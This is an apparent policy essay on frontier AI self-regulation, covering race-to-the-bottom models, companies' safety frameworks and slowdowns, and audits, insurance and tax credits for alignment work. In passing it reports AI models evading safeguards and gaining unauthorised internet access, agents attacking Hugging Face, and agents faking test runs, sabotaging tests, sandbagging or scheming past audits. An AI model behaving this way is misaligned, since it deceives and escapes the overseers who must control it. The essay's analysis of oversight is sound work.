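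Later research made the programme look worse on pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 factories from 1988 to 2001 and tried to separate the programme's effect from existing differences between companies that joined and those that didn't. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives Dow Chemical as an example. Local pressure to clean up a Dow factory in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, but it wouldn't directly change what a Dow factory in Louisiana releases, so the Louisiana factory's releases can show the effect of joining. The published paper estimates that membership raised a factory's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar factories outside the programme.

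The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), membership cut accidents by 69%, or about three a year for every 100 factories. Another method gave a much smaller reduction, about 0.7 a year for every 100 factories. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while the neighbours breathe most of the pollution, which may be why the same code reduced accidents but not pollution. If so, AI developers are more likely to keep promises to protect their model weights than promises to test whether their models can help with weapons. Disclosure scores and published frameworks would not reveal this difference.

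The programme did protect the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that after it began, an accident at one chemical company did less damage to the others. A programme can therefore improve its members' publicity without reducing their pollution. The usual remedy is outside checks, and the programme made third-party certification compulsory in 2005. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, detected no significant effect on accidents.

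Wang and colleagues found that members of the Frontier Model Forum score much better than other signatories. This doesn't necessarily conflict with King and Lenox's finding, because King and Lenox measured pollution, and Wang and colleagues' scores were based only on documents. Every Responsible Care member had adopted the ten principles and six codes, so a researcher who scored chemical companies on their written policies would probably have ranked the members first.

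King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the nuclear industry's own inspection body, which was backed by a regulator. The institute twice passed its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. SB 53 gives California a much weaker version of this power. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The fine also gives a developer a reason to promise less, or more vaguely, when it next revises the framework.

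## Does safety last when rivals press ahead?

If rivals release models sooner because they test less, a developer revising its safety framework can keep its standards and fall behind, or lower them to keep up. Some theorists expect this pressure to lower everyone's standards. But Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks one careful company can lead the others to raise theirs.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out the pessimistic case in a model that a journal published in 2016. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum called μ. Each then chooses its level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score wins:

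score = c − s

The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it builds an AI that works, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Safety lowers a team's score, so cutting it raises the chance of winning. Suppose there are two teams, μ and e are both 1, and neither knows either team's capability. Both start at total safety. If one cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point, which raises its expected payoff by 0.01. The cut also adds one percentage point to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The team gains overall, and the other team has the same reason to cut. Neither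 gains from further cuts once both reach s = 0.5. Each team then has the same chance of winning as it had at the start, but the winner's AI has a 50% chance of causing a disaster.

With n teams, s = μ / (e × n), or total safety if that exceeds 1. More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by cutting corners.

What the teams know about each other also matters. With μ = 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

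| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Once the teams know where they stand, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, so a close race is the most dangerous. If enmity between the teams (e) is 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead, choosing a safety level above 0.3 would let the runner-up win by taking almost no precautions.

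Extra teams can occasionally make the race safer. When capability matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own strength, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

In this model the teams treat a disaster as the worst possible outcome, yet they still cut corners on safety. Founders who fear a catastrophe could therefore still cause one. But the model leaves out customers, courts and laws, and it assumes that every precaution costs speed and that the race ends. AI companies may instead be in a race that never ends, in which a company that comes second this year can lead next year.

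### The case for a race to the top

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives the fullest account of the opposite view, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". The idea is to show that responsible practices are possible and then use "market-like forces" to spread them, rather than to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Rivals can copy safety techniques that a careful company publishes. They may also have to match its practices to recruit good researchers, and its published analyses of risk help the public oversee the whole industry.

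Amodei's main evidence comes from recruiting. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He writes that, "almost without fail", those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. The mechanism is plausible, and few people are better placed to see it. But Amodei names no practice or company when he makes this claim, which supports the strategy on which he founded Anthropic.

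Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will cite a practice whether or not it mattered to them, which would give rivals a false impression of what attracts staff.

Amodei admits that although the leading company has the most influence on the others, by staying ahead it also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore draws rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, and he thinks Anthropic's own safety standards are far too low to justify this. The race model partly supports his objection, since a new team makes the race more dangerous unless the good its example does outweighs the added risk. Amodei answers that others would build powerful AI anyway.

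### When rivals can afford to be careful

Whether a careful company is copied or overtaken depends partly on what each company earns in either case. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, set this out as a game between two developers when all three worked at OpenAI. Suppose one developer's yearly profit depends on both companies' choices as follows:

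| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| Developer rushes | $12 billion | $4 billion |

The developer earns $2 billion more by rushing, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both rush and earn $4 billion each, when they could have earned $10 billion by being careful. Trusting its rival wouldn't change the developer's choice, because it earns more by rushing even if it is certain that its rival will be careful.

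Now suppose courts and customers punish a company that rushes while its rival is careful, so that it earns $8 billion instead of $12 billion. Being careful then pays more than rushing if the developer thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too. If a company that was careful while its rival rushed also earned $3 billion instead of $2 billion, a chance of just over one in three would be enough.

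Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to a number in the example:

- *High trust*: each developer thinks the others will probably be careful.
- *Shared upside*: being careful together pays well (the $10 billion).
- *Low exposure*: being careful alone doesn't cost much (the $2 billion, or better $3 billion).
- *Low advantage*: a company gains little by rushing while others are careful (the $12 billion, or better $8 billion).
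- *Shared downside*: if everyone rushes, everyone does badly (the $4 billion).

Like AI developers, drug companies gain from being early, but they don't race to the bottom on safety, probably because regulation, liability and customers have made careless drug development expensive. AI developers face weaker versions of the same pressures, and the more closely matched they are, the more each can gain by rushing.

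Repeated competition helps sustain cooperation, because a company that breaks an understanding with its rivals this year can expect them to retaliate next year. But if AI advances very quickly, the race may be over before anyone can retaliate. Cooperation also needs clear terms, because companies can't punish a breach they can't identify. In 2018 OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building human-level general AI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. That would make losing the race much less damaging, but OpenAI would decide which rivals qualified.

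### Safety frameworks spread, then loosened

The early history of safety frameworks looks like a race to the top. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within eight months of Anthropic, before companies promised at the Seoul summit to write them, and others came later. Governments were also asking for these documents, so Anthropic's example wasn't the only cause. Rivals copied the idea of a framework more than its content, since Stelling and colleagues gave the median framework only about half of Anthropic's score.

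Some leading developers made their safeguards depend on what rivals did. Anthropic's October 2024 policy let it lower its required safeguards if another developer reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. If the race to the top were working fully, the leading frameworks would have become stricter as the others caught up.

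In April 2025, OpenAI adopted a similar rule, saying it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first check that the danger had actually changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and not to meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had argued that one company's security measures are worth much less if the rest of the field doesn't adopt them.

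In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development. Its new policy listed the steps it would take regardless of what its rivals did, and separately the stronger safeguards it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It still promised to delay development if it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. This resembles the race model's result that a team can be only as careful as its lead allows.

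Each of these clauses is reasonable on its own. If a rival already sells a model that helps people make nerve agents, a careful developer prevents less harm by holding back a similar one. But when several companies have such clauses, a lapse by one can justify a lapse by the next, and standards can fall without anyone deciding that they should. Armstrong and colleagues describe the same process, in which each team reduces its precautions slightly in response to the others.

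Competition may not explain all of the loosening. A company might also drop a threshold because it can't determine from its tests whether a model has crossed it. But if that were the only reason, the company would have no need to mention its rivals.

### The calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours Elon Musk had written that "Dario is right", Sam Altman had agreed that the companies needed to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said the essay pointed towards the right path.

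In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. By 2026, he wrote, they were an "almost endless gold mine" of such lessons, and AI had begun to speed up its own development. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

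Amodei proposed three steps but committed Anthropic only to the first, giving outside evaluators employee-like access. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which would partly need government support because of legal obstacles. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei warned that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over Chinese developers, those developers would overtake them.

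David Sacks, the former White House adviser who had accused Anthropic of stirring up fear, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, it would show that they wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules written in their own favour, or were playing election politics. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, ABC News reported.

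OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models that month after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic was still telling investors in October that it would not slow down alone.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic then slowed down a little anyway. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. He said the delay of at least six weeks would let the company improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, and that no particular incident had prompted it. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance the frontier to work such as alignment. Anthropic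 would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

The delay may be a real sacrifice. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's revenue at $16.8 billion in the third quarter, up 45% in three months. Pushing back all of the company's growth by six weeks would reduce revenue in a quarter like that by about $2.6 billion. The cost is probably much smaller, because Anthropic's existing models stay on sale. Outsiders also can't tell whether the company was ready to start in November, and Anthropic itself benefits from better security for its weights, which are its own property.

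Anthropic was also in a good position to be patient, because a slowdown that affected everyone equally would keep the leader in front. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and argued against trusting the industry to police itself.

### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's reply

A week before Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a way for companies to slow down together. Developers would adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining. Perplexity expresses the same measure on a different scale. No developer would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that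 Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, although he acknowledged that they would show competitors where the company stood. On 30 November, hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Greg Brockman called for evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing its own loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. But Kaplan saw three problems with a limit based on loss. It ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to write code and solve problems, and so misses much of what makes a model capable. Companies could easily game it. It would also push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

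By early December, the companies had done some things alone and left others until their rivals or governments joined in:

| Step | Who has acted | Does it depend on others? |
|---|---|---|
| Give outside evaluators employee-like access | Anthropic has begun; OpenAI promised to follow | No |
| Delay training | OpenAI in September, Anthropic in November | No, though OpenAI acted after a security failure |
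| Wait 14 days before using a new model for research on more capable ones | Anthropic, as an experiment | No |
| Publish pretraining loss | OpenAI, then Anthropic | OpenAI went first and Anthropic responded in kind |
| Set limits on capability | OpenAI has proposed them | Yes, the limits are meant to be shared |
| Limit the rate of progress across the industry | Amodei has proposed it | Yes, on rivals and partly on government support |
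| Reach agreements with China | Amodei has proposed it | Yes, on governments |

The companies took the steps that meant a few weeks' delay or less secrecy, but made the steps that could set them back in the race depend on what others did. Askell and colleagues' condition of low exposure would predict this. But the evaluators are good evidence for a race to the top, because Altman promised to match Anthropic's step within days, and Amodei says the White House accord called for similar steps across the industry.

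Publishing the loss figures could make the race safer or more dangerous. In the race model, teams that learn each other's capabilities usually take more risks, and OpenAI and Anthropic have just shown each other where they stand. But the teams in that model can't make agreements, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach. Publishing the figures will have been worth the risk if it leads to a limit that both companies can check. Otherwise, each company will only have learned how close its rival is.

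### Why nuclear operators policed each other

American nuclear operators did learn to hold each other to a standard. In December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and shares what each operator learns from failures. Operators had a strong reason to fund it, because a second bad accident could have turned the public and the regulator against every reactor in the country. Even the owner of a well-run plant stood to lose a great deal if a careless operator had a meltdown elsewhere.

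Chemical companies shared a reputation, but their Responsible Care programme protected it without cutting their pollution. Askell and colleagues, like King and Lenox, think INPO, the nuclear industry's safety body, did better because it had a regulator behind it. Nuclear utilities also had less reason to undercut each other, because most were regional monopolies. An operator in Ohio lost no customers by helping one in Georgia run its reactor safely.

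AI developers share a reputation to some extent. After the attack on Hugging Face, Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. But developers also compete for the same customers, and one can benefit from another's trouble. OpenAI announced its deal with the Pentagon at about the time the Pentagon cut off Anthropic. Sharing safety knowledge can also help a rival build a better product, because a test for a dangerous ability may reveal a profitable one. An accident at a Chinese developer could frighten the American public too, and American developers have no way to inspect their Chinese rivals.

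Outside evaluators with access to several companies could do part of INPO's job by comparing developers' practices. They would still need a regulator behind them, and the White House accord doesn't provide one. Amodei wants legislation that goes further, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). It would require testing by government agencies or organisations they license, put evaluators inside the companies, and block the training or release of models whose safeguards had not kept up with their capabilities. In countries that passed such a law, a careful company's rivals could not legally skip the same precautions.

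## Which pressures reach alignment work?

If a coding model invents a function, the program crashes and the programmer complains the same day. If a model working inside its developer's own systems quietly weakens the tests for the next model, no customer finds out. Suppose each fault would cost $5 million to fix. Fixing the invented functions might keep $50 million in subscriptions from going to a rival, but fixing the sabotage would keep none. A developer that responded only to customer pressure would therefore fix only the invented functions.

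The pressure a failure puts on a developer depends on who notices it and who suffers. Wrong answers, leaked data and offensive replies hurt customers, who soon notice and can leave. A model that helps with a cyberattack hurts strangers, but they can at least learn of the attack and sue. A model that conceals its aims may hurt nobody until it acts on them, so nobody has a reason to complain before then.

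Customers push developers towards some alignment work. A programmer who catches a coding agent claiming to have run tests it skipped will want that deception fixed. But customers can judge only the behaviour they see. Training that punishes visible deception could make a model honest or just better at hiding its deception, and for a while customers couldn't tell the difference.

### Who can see five alignment practices

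Pressure on a developer to adopt a safety practice works well when the people applying it can find out whether the developer follows the practice, gain something if it does, and penalize it if it doesn't. Few pressures meet all three conditions for alignment work.

Before release, developers test models for deception by putting them in situations where lying would help them reach a goal. They also test for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. Customers and investors can read the results in a system card but can't tell how thorough the testing was. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reviewed outside testing as of December 2025 and found that it increasingly covered tendencies such as deception, but that public reports often left out the methods.

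Interpretability researchers use the numbers inside a model to try to work out what it is computing, which might reveal an aim that never appears in its output. The benefit may be years away, and a developer that publishes a method can't stop its rivals from using it, as the law professor Yonathan Arbel points out in *Catalytic Regulation* (2026). A company could close its interpretability team without customers noticing, but its researchers would notice immediately, and some could leave to work elsewhere.

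Developers also use their own models to write code and run experiments, and they can monitor what those models do. Outsiders see almost none of this. Monitoring benefits developers because a misbehaving agent can damage their systems, and they may be sued if the damage spreads, as OpenAI was after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Large developers must also send California their assessments of the risks from internal use, which gives the state a partial view.

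Outside evaluators' access is easier to see, because they can usually say whether a developer granted it, but its depth is harder to judge. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators could use a model only as an ordinary customer would, and that system cards sometimes didn't name the evaluators.

A developer can also publish conditions under which it would halt training, for example if a model became dangerous faster than its safeguards improved. Outsiders can read these conditions but don't know whether a model has met them. Halting also delays the next product, which customers and investors want.

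| Practice | Customers | Investors | Liability and insurance | Founders and staff | Expected regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception tests before release | Some: they notice lies about their own work, but not hidden aims | Weak: they can read the results but few can judge them | Some: a record of testing helps a developer show reasonable care | Strong: they run the tests and see the results | Some: California requires summaries of risk assessments |
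| Research into internal workings | Weak: it rarely improves the product they buy today | Weak: it costs money now and rivals can copy it | Weak: courts look to common practice, and no standard requires it | Strong: scarce researchers want to do it | Weak: no law requires it |
| Monitoring of models used inside the company | Weak: they never see these models | Some: a break-in can lower the value of their shares | Strong once outsiders are hurt, weak before | Some: they can see the gaps, but monitoring may slow their work | Some: California receives assessments, and the White House accord promises internal controls |
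| Access for outside evaluators | Some: a report reassures buyers who can't check for themselves | Weak: they mostly ask for policies and oversight | Mixed: an insurer could demand it, but the findings could help a plaintiff | Some: they can argue for it, at some risk to their jobs | Strong: Illinois will require audits |
| Conditions for halting training | Opposed: they want the next model | Opposed: a halt delays their returns | Weak: the worst disasters would cost more than the company owns | Some: a few resign over it, but companies carry on | Weak: California enforces the developer's framework but lets the developer write it |

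Nobody has measured how strongly each pressure affects alignment work, so these judgments rest on who can see the work and who gains from it. Pressure from founders and staff looks strongest, but OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how little influence some staff have. A founder who believes in a practice can also later decide that competition makes it impractical.

Customers, investors and insurers can't reward alignment work they can't see, so most proposals to strengthen their influence start by letting a trustworthy party inspect that work. Tomei and colleagues favour using markets to govern AI, but they don't claim that markets alone can protect the public.

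### Audits that look behind the published reports

Brundage and colleagues propose that outside auditors check developers' safety claims against confidential evidence and then publish their conclusions without revealing that evidence. Companies already show financial auditors sensitive records on similar terms.

The auditors would examine the whole company because a developer has many models, including research versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An audit of the public chatbot alone could correctly find it well controlled and miss a riskier model that only employees use.

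The proposal has four levels of audit:

| Level | Length | What auditors could do | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Test several versions of a model, read the reasoning it writes out before answering, switch off some safety filters and interview key staff | Yes |
| 2 | Months at least | Repeat some of the developer's own tests, look for sandbagging, read records of decisions and past incidents, and interview staff across the company | Within months, with investment |
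| 3 | Several years | Inspect the internals of every model and investigate any area of concern | No |
| 4 | Continuous | Detect deliberate deception by the company | No |

A level 1 audit could check tests for deception. Auditors would need level 2 to find out whether a developer monitors its internal models or follows its own rules on halting, because that takes records and interviews. Even with complete access, auditors couldn't tell for sure whether a model conceals its aims, because they have no reliable way to read them. Brundage and colleagues thought in January that models were at least a few months from being able to get past an audit by scheming, and those few months are now over.

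A developer would choose and pay its own auditor, so an auditor that found too much could lose a client. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. An auditor specializing in frontier AI could hardly avoid depending on a few clients, because there are only a dozen or so developers to audit.

To limit conflicts of interest, the paper proposes disclosure of auditors' financial ties, a waiting period for people moving between auditors and developers, and standard contracts that could stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. It also proposes a body to inspect the auditors, like the one that oversees audits of American listed companies. These rules would help, but the paper concedes that financial auditing still struggles with conflicts of interest after decades of reform. Many of its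 authors also work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI and would gain business if audits spread, including METR, Apollo Research and Trout's employer, AIUC.

Dependence on the developer is already a practical problem. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, provided by OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR also used a model from the same family as the ones that took part in the attack. A small nonprofit might have struggled to pay for an equally thorough inquiry itself, though this dependence doesn't show that METR's findings were wrong.

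Auditors also need a standard to check against. Few laws specify how safe a model must be, so an auditor may only be able to confirm that a developer followed its own framework, however vague.

Developers have let outsiders examine their models and safety work. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of its models committing sabotage among the first level 1 audits. Outsiders also reviewed OpenAI's safety work on its open-weight model gpt-oss, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's systems. British and American government testers found problems in unreleased models that developers then fixed, which is the best evidence that outside access changes what reaches the public.

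Anthropic has begun giving evaluators employee-like access, which resembles how American regulators supervise large banks and nuclear plants. Brundage and colleagues think such embedded auditors could help make the higher levels possible.

None of this needed legislation, and audits can stay voluntary if enough customers or insurers ask for them. But buyers who prefer audited models would have little effect on developers that barely depend on customers, such as Safe Superintelligence, which does not prioritize outside sales.

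Illinois will require yearly audits of whether developers comply with its AI safety law, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The auditor must have relevant experience and get access to all the material it needs, according to DLA Piper (2026), a law firm. That is more access than most evaluators had in 2025. But the audits may not check whether a model is aligned if the developer's framework barely covers alignment.

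### Compulsory insurance against catastrophe

Insurers could do most good in the rare disasters that they prefer to exclude, so Trout wants a law that would force a few frontier developers to buy cover for named catastrophes, with these terms:

- Each policy would pay at least about $2 billion.
- Insurers could not exclude harm from biological or chemical weapons, failures of critical infrastructure, or widespread failures of AI agents.
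- Only insurers with a high rating for financial strength would qualify.
- A developer could not insure itself through a captive subsidiary.

Trout expects no insurer to sell such a policy willingly, because the market would probably fail for cover far above $500 million. The government would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, which they would own. If they refused, it could make insurance companies form a pool, which would charge developers more than a mutual would. Either way, one specialist insurer would cover the whole frontier industry. Developers could also lend engineers to a mutual, as nuclear operators have done.

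Trout's contacts quoted annual premiums of 6 to 10% of the cover for smaller policies. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. That is roughly 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so the largest developers could afford it.

An insurer that could lose $2 billion would have a reason to require developers to monitor their internal models and give outside evaluators access, and it could check that they did both. If the law barred developers from training frontier models without insurance, an insurer could also stop a reckless developer from training by withdrawing its cover. Interpretability research would benefit less directly, though a single insurer could fund it for all its clients.

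Schwarcz and Wolff object that insurers can't compare developers' risks, and this objection is strongest for alignment. Trout replies that a government agency would struggle with the same uncertainty, and that insurers can make cover conditional on good practices without pricing them exactly. That could work for monitoring, but it may work less well for deception tests, which an insurer can require without knowing whether they work.

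Trout himself identifies another problem. If courts judge a developer against its peers, an insurer that covers all of them has little reason to raise the industry's standards, because higher standards would make its clients easier to sue. Such an insurer would help careless developers catch up but might not push the best ones to improve, and even the best alignment methods are immature. Trout therefore prefers strict liability.

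Mandatory insurance would need legislation, and so would a move to strict liability. Once a law compelled developers to buy insurance, their response to the insurer's demands would no longer be purely voluntary. No such mandate is in force for frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues suggest a milder step that governments could take without a general mandate, which is for agencies to require explicit AI insurance from the developers they buy from.

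### Tax credits and government purchasing

Arbel and the tax scholar Mirit Eyal propose a tax credit for safety research, which would reward developers for safety work instead of penalising them for neglecting it. Suppose an interpretability project costs $10 million and the developer expects $9 million of benefit from it. A 20% credit would cut the cost to $8 million, so the project would go ahead.

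Arbel's model is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for research into rare diseases and was followed by the approval of hundreds of treatments over the next few decades. The companies already had money but little reason to spend it on so few patients. Arbel sees the same problem at OpenAI, which promised a fifth of its computing power to alignment but used it for other things.

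A tax credit would encourage interpretability and deception research, which the other pressures mostly don't. It would not lead developers to adopt halting conditions, because releasing a powerful model a few months earlier could be worth far more to them than any credit.

Tax officials would have to tell safety research from ordinary product development, which is hard even for specialists. Scores on many safety tests rise as models become more capable, so a company can look safer without having done any safety work. Arbel replies that companies already have every reason to invest in capabilities, and that setting up an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy would be irrational. He and Eyal also propose audits. But without any elaborate scheme, a company could claim the credit for work it would have done anyway, such as training a chatbot to follow instructions, and the public would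 pay for no extra safety.

Arbel also suggests a discount for customers, such as a 10% tax credit on each token they buy from a certified model. The certificate could cover resistance to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only while that serves its hidden aims. Even a travel agency that never thinks about hidden aims would then have a reason to choose the certified model, and foreign developers selling to Americans would have a reason to qualify. The scheme would work only as well as the test behind the certificate, and no test can yet rule out hidden aims.

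Governments can also influence developers as customers. Arbel would give careful developers priority in federal contracts and faster security clearance, while Brundage and colleagues would require audits before agencies buy AI for uses such as health and defence. The obvious objection is that the Pentagon, the largest public buyer, punished Anthropic for keeping limits on its model. Arbel rightly cites the dispute as proof of how much federal purchasing matters, but the same power can push developers toward or away from safety practices, depending on who runs the department.

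Arbel's tax credits and purchasing preferences are still proposals. A tax credit would need legislation, but developers could choose whether to claim it. Agencies can often set conditions for suppliers under their existing powers, and a developer that disliked the conditions could decline the contract.

### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, of Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would create a market in regulation. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, describe a system that would work like this:

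1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a low rate of accidents in self-driving cars.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show they achieve that outcome.
3. It requires every company in the industry to buy the services of a licensed regulator.
4. It audits the regulators to make sure that they keep achieving the outcome.

The aim is to combine the skills of private companies with goals that an elected government chooses. Regulators could build their own tools, including AI that continuously samples a company's systems. An earlier version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), explains that the government would set how well private regulators must serve public goals, and the regulators would compete to meet that standard at lower cost, not to exceed it.

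A private regulator could in principle inspect all five alignment practices, including the conditions for halting training. But private regulation depends on outcomes that a government can measure. Accidents and fraudulent payments happen often enough to count. A government can't compare regulators by how many AI takeovers they have prevented, so it would have to judge their methods. That requires much of the technical skill that private regulators are supposed to supply.

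Developers would also prefer a lenient regulator, and many of the people qualified to regulate them would come from their own staff. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, raises this problem about a similar proposal and notes that former employees may still own shares in a developer. He suggests making them sell their shares, keeping recent industry employees off the boards of private regulators, and capping the proportion of staff with industry experience. To prevent leniency, Hadfield and Clark would have the government audit the regulators it licenses. Audits would catch a regulator that ignores obvious failures, but a government that can't judge alignment work would find it hard to catch one whose checks are superficial. Clark's own company would be among those regulated, though it would also have to pay for the regulation.

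SB 813, one of two laws on AI evaluators that California Governor Newsom signed in September, requires a state agency to set up a process for designating "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028. These organizations may charge the companies they assess, but can't accept a fee that depends on the result. The companion law sets standards of independence, transparency and integrity for the auditors on the state's register, CIO Dive reported. Under the final text of SB 813, no developer has to hire a verifier (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), so the scheme is voluntary for developers even though a law created it.

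An early version of the bill gave developers a stronger reason to take part. If someone sued over an injury, the court would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case, so victims have a better chance of winning than under the early version.

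BSA, a software industry group, opposed SB 813 as premature and said it did too little to ensure that the verifiers were competent. OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, announced the company's support in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. This was a small commitment, because the law required nothing of OpenAI. In September, OpenAI also endorsed mandatory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). That is a more substantial commitment if Congress acts on it.

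Other states have gone less far. Virginia ordered a study of independent verification in April, according to Fathom (2026), which promotes the idea, and Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot.

The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in Congress, is the closest thing to Hadfield and Clark's system. A federal centre would license private verifiers, and every large frontier developer would have to hire at least one. The verifiers would assess whether the developer adequately controls catastrophic risks, including loss of control over a model, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the draft's sponsors. They would report to the centre after twice-yearly audits (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). These checks would reach alignment more directly than an audit of whether a developer follows its own framework.

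The draft would also override many state AI laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) calls it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thinks it would override so much state law that it would do more harm than good as written. The FRONTIER Act, the July bill that also proposed audits, grew out of this larger draft, according to Baeza Garcia. Congress has passed neither, so no federal law yet requires a developer to let anyone check its alignment work.
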